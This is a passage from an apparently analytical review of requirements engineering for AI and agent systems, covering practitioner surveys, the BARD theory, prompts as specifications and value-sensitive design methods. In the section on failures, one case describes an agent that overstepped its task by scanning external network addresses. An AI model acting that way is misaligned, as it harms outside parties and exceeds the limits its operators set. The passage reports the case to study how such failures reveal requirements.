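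The more recent survey of agents by Ge and colleagues covers 355 papers, of which 215 deal with testing and only 26 with requirements. The true numbers are larger, because the survey leaves out more than 1,000 eligible preprints for which the researchers found no evidence of publication. Even so, teams seem to have many more ways to check an agent's behaviour than to decide what that behaviour should be.

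The individual methods show the same imbalance. One stops an agent from acting when it lacks information or permission. If someone asks the agent to process a bonus, the request must identify the employee, the amount and the reason, and the agent asks for whatever is missing. Some actions also need a person's approval. The researchers used simulated workplaces to test whether the agent paused when it should and whether it refused too often. But somebody else has to write the policy that determines which actions need approval.

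Axetorn and colleagues did start with the people concerned. They interviewed six employees about what would make them trust a chatbot for personnel questions, then refined the findings in a two-day workshop with five AI experts. They turned worries about unreliable answers into two requirements: the chatbot must cite sources that employees can verify, and it must decline to answer when it has no supporting information. Readers can trace each requirement to a concern, but Ge and colleagues point out that the project offers no comparative evidence on whether the interviews missed anything they should have covered. They call for methods of resolving conflicts between stakeholders and updating their agreement as an agent changes.

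### The Gdańsk process

In *Addressing Challenges in AI-based Systems Development*, Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz of Gdańsk University of Technology tried to provide the complete process that is missing according to the reviews. They collected 16 challenges from five papers, though two of these, legal restrictions and freedom from discrimination, come only from Vogelsang and Borg's interviews with four data scientists. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz then compared four industry guides and chose the Project Management Institute's 2016 guide to requirements management because it covers a wide range of project activities. They kept its process, reasoning that an AI project is unlikely to be able to skip elicitation or evaluation, and added 19 practices.

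Suppose the hospital follows this process to develop its alarm. It begins by establishing what problem the alarm should solve, a stage to which Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz add nothing. The work then runs as follows:

1. **Planning.** The hospital brings in a data scientist, a legal expert and, if the team lacks the skills, a statistician. It makes sure that the stakeholders cover different cultures and viewpoints. It also sets aside time to define performance measures and explain them to nurses and managers.
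2. **Elicitation.** The team creates a separate category for data requirements and holds workshops to reconcile different views. It looks up what the best existing systems achieve, so that nobody expects an alarm that is always right. If possible, it trains a technical prototype on a small dataset and shows it to the staff.
3. **Analysis.** Requirements about data and explanations get high priority. The team weighs a large dataset of doubtful quality against a smaller, more reliable one. An independent third party may choose the test data, because developers might otherwise tune the alarm to data they had picked themselves.
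4. **Evaluation.** The team checks the alarm against the measures it agreed with the stakeholders, and returns to elicitation or analysis if necessary.
5. **Closure.** The team records its datasets, models and measures so that the next project can reuse what it learned.

Throughout, the team follows a special procedure for tracking changes to data and models.

Some of these prompts could make a difference. An analyst who knows nothing about recall would meet a statistician before the threshold was set, and a data scientist might ask which patients are missing from the records. Having someone independent choose the test data helps counter developers' incentive to make their own system look good.

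But most of the practices specify who should take part and what they should discuss. Nobody can state the correct output for each input, and the process offers one practice to deal with this: allowing more time and resources to define measures and acceptance criteria and to educate stakeholders about them. For profiling, in which a system infers users' characteristics and filters information accordingly, it recommends guiding stakeholders to a consensus on how much they want. Two hospitals could follow all 19 practices and still set different thresholds, for instance because one asked doctors and the other asked patients. The process would ensure that both discussed the question, which has some value, but it wouldn't standardise how they discussed it or what they decided.

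Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz relied partly on their own judgement to create this process. They found the 19 extra practices by brainstorming, with the literature as one input, and say they cannot trace the origin of every idea, so two other analysts might have produced a different 19. They report encouraging early feedback from interviews with industry experts but give no results. They also say theirs is the first complete process for AI. That may be right, but Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list 13 contributions on the requirements process, including one for government data mining and one for unmanned aircraft. A team looking for a standard process would have to choose among these too.

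### Whether anyone follows the documents

Published guidance does not show whether developers follow it. Even researchers seem to make little use of the general standards. In Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues' table of established practices applied to AI, only four studies use ISO standards, and those standards concern car safety or the quality of software and data. The table does not list ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. Some of the studies may have followed it without mentioning it, since its steps resemble ordinary practice, and companies may use it more than researchers do.

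More specific recommendations can also go unused. Ahmad and colleagues describe a study in which Shin and colleagues worked out data requirements for AI systems that monitor household energy use, such as how often to sample consumption. Low sampling rates made the algorithms perform badly, yet Shin and colleagues found that similar projects did not apply such requirements.

Written instructions inside a project are only slightly better evidence. Ge and colleagues describe a study in which Galster and colleagues searched 2,926 software repositories for files that configure AI coding tools. The presence of a file doesn't show that the tool uses it, or that its instructions match what the team wants.

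It is even harder to show that following a document helps. In the case study at the health-care start-up, the team found new requirements and communicated better while using a published framework. But the study had no comparison, and any series of structured meetings might have had the same effect. Studies that report success may also be more likely to be published. In Ahmad's first review, 8 of the 18 empirical studies neither reported negative results nor discussed threats to their validity. A fair test would give similar teams the same problem, have only some of them use the method, and compare the requirements they found.

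## What practitioners say they do

Asking developers is a quicker way to find out whether they follow a method. Researchers have questioned people who train machine-learning models and, more recently, people who build agents. The answers are good evidence of who usually defines the requirements, which techniques people use and what they find hard, but poor evidence of whether the requirements were right. For example, both analysts who specified the meeting scheduler could truthfully have reported in a survey that they interviewed the office manager, wrote a specification and got it approved, even though one of them had overlooked the colleagues who never reply.

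### Machine-learning projects before 2025

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed two data scientists in research and two in industry, and concluded in 2019 that data scientists were making most of the decisions in machine-learning projects. They chose what the model should aim for, which data to use and how to check the result. Vogelsang and Borg thought these decisions called for someone who understood the business and its stakeholders. An interviewee with more than 20 years' experience said customers didn't understand the performance measures, which left them little able to correct the data scientists. He had more success with lift, which is how many times better a model does than random choice. Suppose a model has to find women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of the population. A precision of 60% may sound mediocre, but the lift is 60/15 = 4.

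The same interviewee described a model that did well during development but was useless in operation. People at the client had entered the training data to satisfy an incentive system, so the data didn't reflect reality. An analyst might have discovered this by asking them why they recorded things as they did, but testing the model on more of the same data would not have revealed it.

Four interviews can't show how common such experiences are. *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) combined interviews with a larger survey. The researchers first interviewed 14 developers who had worked on both machine learning and ordinary software, at three companies in Hangzhou. They turned the interviewees' remarks into statements and asked 342 practitioners in 26 countries, about three-quarters of them in China, to rate 31 of these statements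 for their own products. They then compared the responses of the 98 people who worked on machine learning with those of the 244 who did not.

The interviewees had said that requirements are more uncertain in machine learning, but the survey did not confirm this. The machine-learning group agreed slightly more that their requirements were uncertain, but the difference was negligible and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.151). Interviewees had also said that managers of machine-learning projects lack practical guidance, but the two groups gave almost the same answers about this. That counts against the view that only AI lacks a settled method, although the survey statement was about managing software projects in general. Without the survey, Wan and colleagues would have reported both claims as findings. However, they go too far when they infer that requirements are equally definite in both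 kinds of project, since failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

Other differences did hold up. People who worked on machine learning were more likely to say that collecting requirements took many preliminary experiments, and that requirements should allow for performance declining after release. They were less likely to say that their work required frequent communication with clients, which is a little worrying if clients don't understand the measures. Interviewees also described two ways of setting target figures. Sometimes a business stakeholder decides, which one interviewee called the "captain's call", and sometimes project managers work out the targets from studies of users. For the hospital's alarm, the first way could mean that a manager picks setting B, and the second that somebody asks patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed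 case.

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey specifically about requirements, which 188 practitioners in 25 countries completed between January and April 2022. Only two called themselves requirements engineers. The respondents considered understanding the problem and its requirements both the most important and the most complex stage of a machine-learning project. The table gives their main answers to four questions, each of which allowed more than one answer.

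| Question | Share of respondents who chose each answer |
|---|---|
| Who deals with requirements? | Project leads 56%, data scientists 55%, business analysts 30%, requirements engineers 11% |
| How do you elicit them? | Interviews 56%, prototypes 44%, scenarios 43%, workshops 43%, observation 37% |
| How do you record them? | Notebooks 37%, user stories 36%, requirements lists 30%, not at all 17% |
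| What is hardest? | Managing customers' expectations 67%, matching requirements to data 57%, resolving conflicts 39%, handling changes 36%, choosing measures 34%, elicitation and analysis 29% |

Keeping requirements in a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists mix code, results and comments, makes it harder for stakeholders to validate them. A nurse is unlikely to open a notebook, but she could read and object to a user story, which is a sentence or two about what a user wants to do and why.

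Few respondents considered elicitation one of the hardest activities. Yet when Alves and colleagues asked them to describe their main problems in their own words, they often mentioned unclear goals and difficulty understanding the business, which elicitation is meant to resolve. Perhaps they find interviews easy to hold and don't connect later confusion with the questions they failed to ask. Respondents also complained that customers and subject experts were unavailable, a problem that better interviewing can't solve.

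The percentages are less exact than they look. Alves and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 56.2% to 56.7% for the share who named project leads. That is much too narrow for 170 answers. By the usual formula, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 170) ≈ 7.5 percentage points,

so the interval should run from about 49% to 64%. The published interval seems to describe the average of 1,000 samples that a computer drew from the same answers. That average becomes more precise with every extra sample, even though nobody has questioned any more people. The large gap between project leads and requirements engineers is safe. But Alves and colleagues also report notebooks as the most common format, and notebooks beat user stories by only about two respondents out of 171. The respondents were not a random sample either, and most came from the researchers' own countries.

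Alves and colleagues conclude that the problems resemble those in conventional software, so established practices may help once adapted. This is consistent with Wan's survey and with Berry's view that the work is not very different.

*Requirements practices and gaps when engineering human-centered Artificial Intelligence systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) is the smallest of the surveys, with 29 complete responses, and comes from the team that wrote two of the literature reviews. Sixteen respondents listed "researcher" among their roles, and three had worked in requirements. Respondents mostly used everyday office software, with 12 writing requirements in Word and 10 in PowerPoint. Eighteen used use cases, which describe step by step how someone interacts with a system, and 16 used user stories. Fifteen specified requirements for data, but only six specified ethical ones. The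 most common complaint, shared by 17 respondents, was that it is unclear what AI models can and cannot do.

Ahmad and colleagues also listed recommendations from Google, Microsoft, Apple and others, and asked respondents which ones belong in requirements work. They concluded that all of them do, because at least one respondent had chosen each, which is a very low bar. Even a unanimous vote would have shown only that respondents approved of the advice, not that teams who follow it end up with better requirements.

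### How teams define requirements for agents

These surveys predate the spread of agents, which choose their own steps and use software tools to carry them out. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed 36 people who had helped define requirements for agents. Twenty-six were developers, and most of the others were product managers or software architects. Twenty-two worked in Europe and the rest in Canada or the United States. Just over half were at companies that build for outside clients. Two or three researchers conducted each interview, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

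The researchers used grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from interviews rather than testing an existing one. They labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into categories and then recruited more people to fill the gaps. The last 11 interviews added nothing new to the categories. They call the resulting theory Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery, or BARD. It holds that teams discover an agent's requirements as they work, rather than settling them at the start. Teams repeat a cycle of scoping, building, evaluating and discovering, and at the end of each phase a tension between two demands moves them to the next.

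Scoping begins with a client who has a vague need. The team works out which parts of the job call for an agent and which parts ordinary software could do. One interviewee recorded these decisions in a matrix, and also described building a small working version on the spot to show the client what was possible. How far a team gets at this stage depends on how much the client already knows about AI. Somebody then has to turn the client's needs into instructions for a language model, and the interviewees disagreed about whether that person is still defining requirements or has started programming.

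In the building phase, developers write those instructions and choose a model and tools. One interviewee estimated that prompting was 80% of the work. Several said that a requirement should state what the model must be able to do, such as answer at a certain speed or run on local machines, and leave the choice of model open. One interviewee objected to using a top model to sort text into categories when another would cost a third or even a tenth as much.

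The second tension is between control and non-determinism (the same request can lead an agent to do different things). Tight rules make an agent predictable but remove the flexibility for which the team chose it. For example, a scheduling agent that may send only three fixed messages won't send an embarrassing one, but it can't deal with a colleague who replies "any day the director is away". Teams accept some unpredictability and set limits according to the risk of the task. The researchers do not describe a rule for deciding how much control a given level of risk justifies.

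Next the team evaluates the agent's behaviour by running collections of test cases, trying unusual situations and repeating the runs. One interviewee worked out the unusual cases with the client, and the agent had to pass at least those. Another said that a language model often generated the test set. This saves time, but the generated tests are unlikely to include a case like the director's diary.

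The third tension, between the client and the technical team, arises because the people who build the agent are usually not the ones who accept it. In most accounts, the client or management made the final decision. Participants who later commented on the theory added that compliance rules, such as the EU AI Act, can block or change a requirement before anyone evaluates the agent.

Practitioners also evaluate AI systems for reasons other than checking requirements. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products based on language models, participants used evaluation results to argue for continued funding and to show that they complied with the law. A team that wants to impress its funders may not choose the test cases most likely to reveal an unmet need. One participant in the study thought evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake".

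In the last phase, failures during evaluation reveal requirements that nobody had written down. The fourth tension is between these requirements and a fixed specification. Teams resolve it by turning each lesson into a criterion for the next round of evaluation, and the cycle starts again. One interviewee said that defining requirements and defining evaluation criteria should be the same thing.

Cannavale and colleagues admit that repeating a cycle is not new in software development. In their view, the novelty is that the requirement changes form along the way. It starts as a description of what the client wants and ends as a set of behaviours the client will accept.

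### The prompt as requirement and implementation

Interviewees disagreed about where requirements end, mostly over the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a language model before any user message. One called writing it a requirements decision and another called it a technical tweak. A third said the prompt was a technical matter if the developers had decided to use a language model, but that the team discussed it while eliciting requirements if the client had asked for one.

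Both sides have a point, because one prompt can contain both kinds of sentence. Suppose the prompt for a scheduling agent includes these three instructions:

- Never reveal the title of a colleague's appointment.
- Check the calendar before drafting a reply.
- Keep every message under 80 words.

The first is a values-specific requirement, and the people in the office should confirm it. The second is an engineer's way of getting the agent to answer correctly, and the office staff don't need to know about it. The third could be either, since the staff may have asked for short messages or a developer may have found that the agent made fewer mistakes when it wrote less. A year later, nobody may remember which. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) describes the same mixture in the prompts of developers who write programs by chatting with a model, but offers only hypotheses about how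 it affects software quality.

Because of this mixture, a developer who rewords a sentence to stop one kind of error can easily change, by accident, what the agent is supposed to do for its users, without asking any of them. One interviewee described the reverse. They often had to revise old prompts because continuous testing had changed the requirement, and called this "a kind of drift".

Participants who commented on the theory said that the prompt often replaces a separate specification. If so, a tester can check whether the agent follows its prompt, but has no other document to check the prompt against. Like the train-door software, an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still fail the people who use it. Cannavale and colleagues recommend that teams keep old versions of their prompts, review them with stakeholders and record which decision each instruction comes from. This seems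 reasonable and easy to do, but they have not tested whether it leads to better agents.

### Requirements that come from failures

Interviewees described failures that revealed a requirement. One team reviewed the cases in which its agent had gone wrong and added a requirement that it should not sound confident without grounds. The product manager delayed the release. Another interviewee had worked with an agent that analysed logs of computer activity. The developers had told the agent to act as an analyst, but it took the role too literally and began to write scripts that scanned network addresses outside the organisation. The interviewee proposed a drastic rewrite of the prompt. Presumably everyone on the project would have agreed beforehand that the agent should not scan other people's computers, but nobody had thought to specify this.

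Ge and colleagues retell a similar case from the engineering blog of the AI company Anthropic. Users of its research system, in which one agent assigns searches to several others, reported that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agents had used the wrong search terms, picked bad sources or run into faulty tools. They began recording what the agents did in each run, and could then find out why the failures happened and fix the causes. Ge and colleagues interpret this to mean that the developers had discovered a new requirement, that they must be able to find out why an answer went wrong.

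Like a prototype, a failure gives people something real to react to. But it leads to a new requirement only if someone notices it and regards it as a failure. The users of the research system could complain because they knew that the missing information existed. If a recruitment agent overlooks a good applicant, she will probably never learn why nobody called her, and the employer won't notice the mistake either. Failures are therefore least likely to reveal the requirements that protect people outside the project.

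Whether teams can work out requirements after release also depends on the setting. An office can tolerate a few clumsy messages from an agent while its developers learn, but a hospital can't wait for missed patients to reveal what its alarm should have done. Cannavale and colleagues expect the theory to apply less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical fields, where teams have to specify more in advance.

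#### A specification that held

One of the 36 interviewees, whose project was small and had a clear scope, did not need the cycle. The team wrote a simple specification at the start, and the first requirements were "pretty spot on" and determined how the project turned out. Another interviewee described building a series of separate prototypes rather than gradually refining a single system.

The small project matters because Cannavale and colleagues regard non-determinism as the reason the cycle exists. If unpredictable behaviour were enough to make advance specification fail, it should have failed there too. A more modest explanation is that the amount of discovery depends on how many situations an agent can get into and how well the team already understands them. An agent that answers questions about one short document leaves less to discover than one that can send emails on behalf of a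 whole department. A single project can't settle this, and the interviewee may have remembered the first specification as better than it was. Still, teams shouldn't assume that discovery by trial is always necessary, or use it as an excuse to skip the interviews.

#### How far to trust the theory

Cannavale and colleagues relied entirely on what people told them, without watching any teams at work or examining their prompts and test sets. They acknowledge that people's accounts can make a messy project sound tidier than it was. Other researchers also have trouble getting direct access. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, calls access to agents in real use a major bottleneck.

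Part of the cycle may also reflect the interviewers' questions, which were organised around the traditional stages of scoping, analysis and validation. That could explain why scoping and evaluation appeared as phases. The dispute over prompts and the discovery of requirements through failures more likely came from the interviewees, since neither corresponds to any of those stages.

Six participants looked at the finished theory and recognised their own work in it. This is some evidence that the description is fair, but they had supplied the material for it, and their agreement does not show that the process works. Thirty-four of the 36 participants were developers, architects or product managers. A study of the people who use the agents might have produced a different list of tensions.

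The theory is also hard to refute. It allows the depth of the cycle to vary with the client's maturity, the type of organisation and the formality of the team, and the paper presents the theory's ability to absorb new evidence as a strength. With enough allowances of this kind, the theory could fit any project. The paper does suggest a useful test: whether the cycle fades when an agent's behaviour is more predictable or when the team doesn't need anyone else's approval.

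If BARD is broadly right, teams that build agents have come to follow something like a standard process, though no one prescribed it, but their techniques vary widely. For example, one team agrees its test cases with the client, while another has a language model write them. The two teams could easily end up with different requirements for the same agent.

### How analysts notice values and emotions

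These studies contain little about how anyone finds out what stakeholders value, though practitioners consider it important when asked. For *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021), interviewers showed software practitioners 58 human values from a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The participants agreed that developers should take values into account and said they already considered some of them, but they did not understand some of the 58 well. The study lists identifying the necessary values before programming starts as a task for the requirements engineer. The survey by Alves and colleagues suggests that most machine-learning projects have nobody in that role.

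Interviews with 12 industry analysts covered stakeholders' values, motivations and emotions in software projects generally, not just in AI. Several analysts recalled times when a common-sense understanding of what people valued or felt had helped them manage a project or design a system. But most regarded such insight as luck, something that "just happened" when they were being particularly perceptive. Only a minority could describe techniques they had developed for gaining it.

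The experts described a similar approach. Before or early in a project, they thought about what might be important to the stakeholders and how the stakeholders might react emotionally. They treated these ideas as hunches and checked them by watching for signs or exploring the subject in conversation. With the meeting scheduler, an expert might guess that the assistant who now arranges the meetings is worried about her job. The expert would then pay attention to how she talks about the new system, and might ask which parts of her work she would like to keep.

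Novices said they would not usually think about values or emotions until a project ran into trouble. They felt their training had neglected the subject, and three were anxious about not knowing how to gather such information or act on it. Some analysts were unwilling to ask stakeholders about values directly, because they thought it would be inappropriate or felt uncomfortable doing so when they saw their own role as technical. They also had good reason to be careful, since they had to keep working with these people afterwards.

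The analysts generally thought that practice varied with experience and individual ability, and that they needed better guidance. The interviewers used the answers to design a method for analysing values. They called some analysts experts and others novices, but seem to have based this on experience rather than any measure of performance. The interviews therefore suggest that more experienced analysts think about values earlier and more deliberately, but don't show that they are more often right.

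It is also unclear what the majority meant by luck. An analyst may notice a stakeholder's discomfort through a skill she can't put into words, and sincerely report that the insight just happened. It may also really have been luck, or she may remember the few guesses that turned out well and forget the others. Interviewers can't tell which explanation is right, but whether the work can be standardised depends heavily on the answer. If it is a skill, somebody could watch skilled analysts, write down what they do and teach it to novices. That a minority could describe their techniques suggests this is at least partly possible. To find out whether the techniques work, somebody would have to compare the analysts' hunches with what the stakeholders turned out to value.

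## How values are turned into requirements

Researchers have written several procedures for turning values into requirements, so that analysts don't have to wait for an insight that "just happened". Each procedure has to turn a value such as "privacy" into a statement that a tester can check. Analysts usually first turn the value into a norm, a rule about how people or systems should behave. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* describes the best-known approach, value sensitive design, as translating core values into concrete standards and then into design requirements.

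The requirement that the meeting scheduler show colleagues only whether an hour is free rests on the norm that colleagues should not learn what someone's appointments are about. But privacy could equally lead to the norm that people should decide for themselves what colleagues see, which would require a setting for each appointment. Both requirements are testable and protect privacy. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* quotes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who writes that the process "is hardly deductive", because designers can specify the same value in more than one way.

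### Starting from a list or from the setting

Before translating values into requirements, the analyst has to decide where to get them. One source is a ready-made list, such as Schwartz's 58 human values or the principles that companies and governments publish for AI, which tend to include fairness, accountability and transparency. The alternative is to question and observe the people concerned and name the values afterwards.

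A list saves time and reminds the analyst of subjects that might not come up. Users often don't raise privacy or transparency themselves, because many people don't experience these abstract things as needs (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*). A list can also make values a respectable subject in a company that has never discussed them. *The Implications of 'Soft' Requirements* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and Bencomo) mentions a framework based on Schwartz's taxonomy in which software teams appoint "value champions" and work values into their user stories.

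The drawback of a list is that analysts tend to find what is on it. Value sensitive design has its own list of 13 values, which its founders call incomplete. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied the approach to AI. Autonomy came up in 17 of them and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability, which is also on the list. Most of the listed values came more often from the literature or the researchers' own views than from the people affected. The meaning of a value also changes with the setting. One of the studies concerned "teen privacy", and a teenager may want privacy from her parents more than from a company.

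Discovery has problems too. When people are asked what they value, they mention preferences as well as moral values. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives the examples of morning tea and a walk in the woods, and argues that such preferences should count for less than moral values. Somebody has to decide which answers are preferences and which are moral values. Interviews and workshops are also expensive, so samples are small and the result depends on who took part.

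Spiekermann and Winkler prefer discovery, and illustrate it with a start-up that planned to offer video consultations with doctors. The start-up anticipated 12 values in its business plan, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholders' representatives identified 253 possible good effects of the same service on values and 214 bad ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of discovery, since business plans aren't written to list values and a long list may contain a lot of trivia. But some of the additions mattered, such as the risk that doctors who rate one another might become dishonest. A general list of values might have included honesty, but it wouldn't have explained why honesty was at risk.

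The two sources can be combined, but the order probably matters, because stakeholders who see a list first may only comment on it. Spiekermann and Winkler begin with open questions and only later check the answers against laws, human rights agreements and lists of principles.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have been developing value sensitive design since the 1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 of its methods. Designers combine these in three kinds of investigation, which they can do in any order and should preferably repeat.

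**Conceptual investigation** means working out who is affected and which values are at stake, mostly by thinking and reading. Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. For the hospital alarm, the nurses are direct stakeholders and the patients are indirect ones, even though their lives are at risk. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many indirect groups as possible. Designers should then give priority to groups that are strongly affected, especially if a moral issue is involved, or to large groups that are somewhat affected. For each group, designers list benefits and harms and match these to values. A harm such as "strangers could see my risk score" clearly concerns privacy, but other matches are less obvious. A robot that keeps someone company might affect the person's welfare, identity or other values.

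**Empirical investigation** means finding out what these people think. An interviewer might ask whether it is all right for the alarm to show a patient's score on a screen in the corridor, and why. Researchers can also change one detail at a time. In a study of public records, they asked people how comfortable they would be if others could search the records by state, city, neighbourhood and finally home address. The answers show roughly where a harmless use becomes an objectionable one, which is much more useful to a developer than knowing that people value privacy.

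**Technical investigation** means examining how an existing design helps or harms the values, or designing something that supports them. Requirements should appear at this stage, which is the least explained. Cociancig and Heuer found that most technical investigations involve "translating" values into design requirements, but that researchers rarely use a predefined method for this.

Friedman and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between designs, called value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (a dam). Of the rest, they favour the options that many people like (the flows). In one project, researchers showed heart patients several ways of storing the password for an implanted device, including a bracelet and a tattoo. Suppose 4 out of 50 patients (8%) had strongly objected to the tattoo. Projects have used thresholds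 of around 7% to 10%, so the tattoo would be discarded at 7% but kept at 10%. Friedman and colleagues call the right threshold an open research question. The rule also counts strong objections without weighing how serious each one is. If a tattoo violated the religion of one patient in 50, that patient's objection alone would not rule it out at either threshold.

#### Manders-Huits's criticisms

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design offers no clear way to identify stakeholders and risks confusing what people value with what they ought to value. For example, a survey may show that everyone in an office accepts that the director can read their private appointments, but this doesn't establish that the practice is fair. She also argues that because value sensitive design has no ethical theory of its own, designers can't justify sacrificing one value for another.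 *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that designers can hide their own opinions behind the method and claim a moral authority they don't have.

The advice about direct and indirect groups helps with identifying stakeholders, but Cociancig and Heuer report that researchers still rarely explain how they carried out their stakeholder analysis. To deal with designers' hidden opinions, Friedman and colleagues recommend separating three sets of values: the designers' own, the stakeholders' and those the project has officially adopted. For example, the designers of a computer simulation for city planning leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat all sides even-handedly, so they scheduled regular design reviews to check that it did.

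The dispute about ethical theory is harder to settle. Friedman and Hendry reply that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and that not committing to a theory leaves designers free to use whichever one suits the project. Manders-Huits proposed adding a substantive theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe did this for care robots, using an ethics of care with four elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, she seems to assume that this framework, together with close attention to context, would resolve any conflict. That seems optimistic, because a robot that lifts patients more safely but responds less to their wishes does better on competence and worse on responsiveness, and the four elements don't determine which matters more.

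Manders-Huits is right that interviews can't justify a trade-off on their own. Designers who used an ethical theory would have to give reasons, which other people could challenge. But they would still have to choose and apply the theory, so two teams could end up with different requirements.

### Value-based requirements engineering

Value-based requirements engineering, a method by Sarah Thew and Alistair Sutcliffe, stays closer to an analyst's ordinary work. It grew out of the interviews with 12 analysts and turns the experts' habit of checking their hunches into a procedure that novices can follow:

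1. The analyst writes a list of hunches about what matters to the stakeholders, based on early interviews, documents or observation.
2. The analyst matches each hunch to a category in a taxonomy of values, motivations and emotions, and prepares probe questions to test it.
3. After each round of interviews, the analyst revises the list and considers how stakeholders may react to new requirements.
4. The analyst uses tables of likely implications to work out requirements and changes to the project.
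5. The analyst looks for clashes between stakeholders and organises negotiations.

The values include trust, security and creativity. Motivations are longer-term personal goals, such as achievement or the good opinion of colleagues. Emotions serve mainly as clues that a proposal conflicts with a value or motivation. The tables link each entry to practical suggestions. For example, people motivated by curiosity may want a system they can extend and may not mind if it takes longer to learn. Novices can label passages in interview transcripts with the categories, while experts may use the taxonomy from memory.

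The analyst may have a hunch that the office assistant is afraid of losing her job to the scheduler. The taxonomy's signs of unspoken fear include missed meetings, vague answers and a lack of eye contact. The assistant has missed two meetings, but she may just have been busy, so the analyst asks which parts of the work she would like to keep. She replies that she knows who shouldn't be in a room together. One analyst might classify this as a wish for her colleagues' esteem and require the scheduler to get her approval before sending invitations. Another might interpret it as a concern about conflict in the office and let anyone mark colleagues they would rather avoid, which could cause considerable trouble. A third might conclude that she needs reassurance from her manager and leave the software unchanged.

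The taxonomy makes all three analysts more likely to ask the question, but it does much less to make them reach the same conclusion. It isn't meant to, because its designers wanted analysts to decide what was appropriate in their own projects. The method also has no procedure for resolving a clash, so analysts have to rely on their ordinary negotiating skills.

### Value-based engineering and its standard

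Despite its similar name, value-based engineering is a different method and covers more of a project. Sarah Spiekermann wrote the first drafts of the standard now called ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 and was vice-chair of P7000, the project at the engineering association IEEE that led to it. The account by Spiekermann and Winkler dates from the drafting stage, so details of the published standard may differ.

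The team first describes what the system will do, in what setting, and which outside services it depends on. This last point matters because patients will blame the video-consultation service if its cloud provider loses their records. Representatives of direct and indirect stakeholders, including critics, then answer three questions, each derived from a tradition in ethics:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have for the people it affects? (utilitarianism)
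- What could it do to people's character if its use became widespread? (virtue ethics)
- Which of these values are so important, according to your own maxims, that you would want everyone to protect them? (duty ethics)

A fourth question should draw on a philosophical tradition from the region where people will use the system. The questions standardise part of the technique, since any team can ask them in the same words. They also partly answer Manders-Huits's objection, because they prompt people to consider what is right as well as what they like. But the answers may reflect all three traditions and still conflict, and the questions don't determine which should prevail.

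A "value expert", trained in ethics and familiar with technology, then sorts the answers. One representative worried that patients might lie on video to get a sick note, and asked whether the service encouraged a lack of accountability. The expert recorded accountability, which the representative had named, and inferred honesty. The expert also decided that remarks about anonymity, data security and control over records all concerned privacy. It took several days to reduce 467 effects to 14 core values. For the start-up, the researchers picked the values that people mentioned most often. But Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequently mentioned values can overshadow more essential ones, and say the expert "should always trust his or her own judgment of relevance". Afterwards the expert has to ask the stakeholders whether the result is right.

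Next, company leaders rank the values. They consider how each fits the business, whether they would publicly endorse it as a principle for everyone, and what laws and human rights agreements require. Stakeholders should broadly agree with the ranking, and the company may decide not to build the system. When values conflict, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend preferring the "higher" one, following the philosopher Max Scheler. They place respect between doctors above efficiency because respect is good in itself, whereas efficiency is good as a means to something else. This test works for that pair but is harder to apply to privacy and health, which are both plausibly good in themselves.

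The ranking can change the whole product. For the start-up, two rankings of the same 14 values led to different plans. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have meant a platform where doctors discuss difficult cases. It would have needed strong privacy protection because doctors would have shared and stored a lot of patient data. The chief executive preferred to put equality first, and planned a help desk that refers any patient to a good specialist and stores as little data as possible.

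The team derives requirements only after that. It breaks each core value down into more specific qualities and consults outside sources, such as data protection law, for qualities that stakeholders missed. Informed consent, for example, is one quality of privacy, and Spiekermann and Winkler derive four requirements from it. The service must describe its use of data in a way patients can understand, obtain consent that is truly voluntary, make it easy to refuse, and take measures to prevent people from consenting to something they don't understand.

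The requirement "in a way patients can understand" is too vague to test. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend setting minimum thresholds. A hypothetical threshold is that nine out of ten patients can correctly name everyone who will receive their data after reading the description. The value of privacy does not determine whether the number should be nine or eight, so somebody has to choose, as with the hospital's alarm.

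The team records the chain from value to quality to requirement in a numbered register, with the names of the managers who approved the priorities. If a requirement concerns the law or a likely threat to someone's life or health, engineers also systematically examine what could prevent the system from meeting it. Spiekermann and Winkler concede that it is hard to measure whether a finished system has achieved its values. They propose judging engineers partly by whether they made a documented effort. An auditor could verify that effort but, as with the general requirements standard, could not tell whether the team had understood its patients.

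### From a patient's privacy to a rule a computer can check

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes the translation further, to rules precise enough for software to look for contradictions among them. The paper demonstrates the method on a network of body sensors that monitor a patient's vital signs to detect emergencies. The patient can allow full or only partial monitoring.

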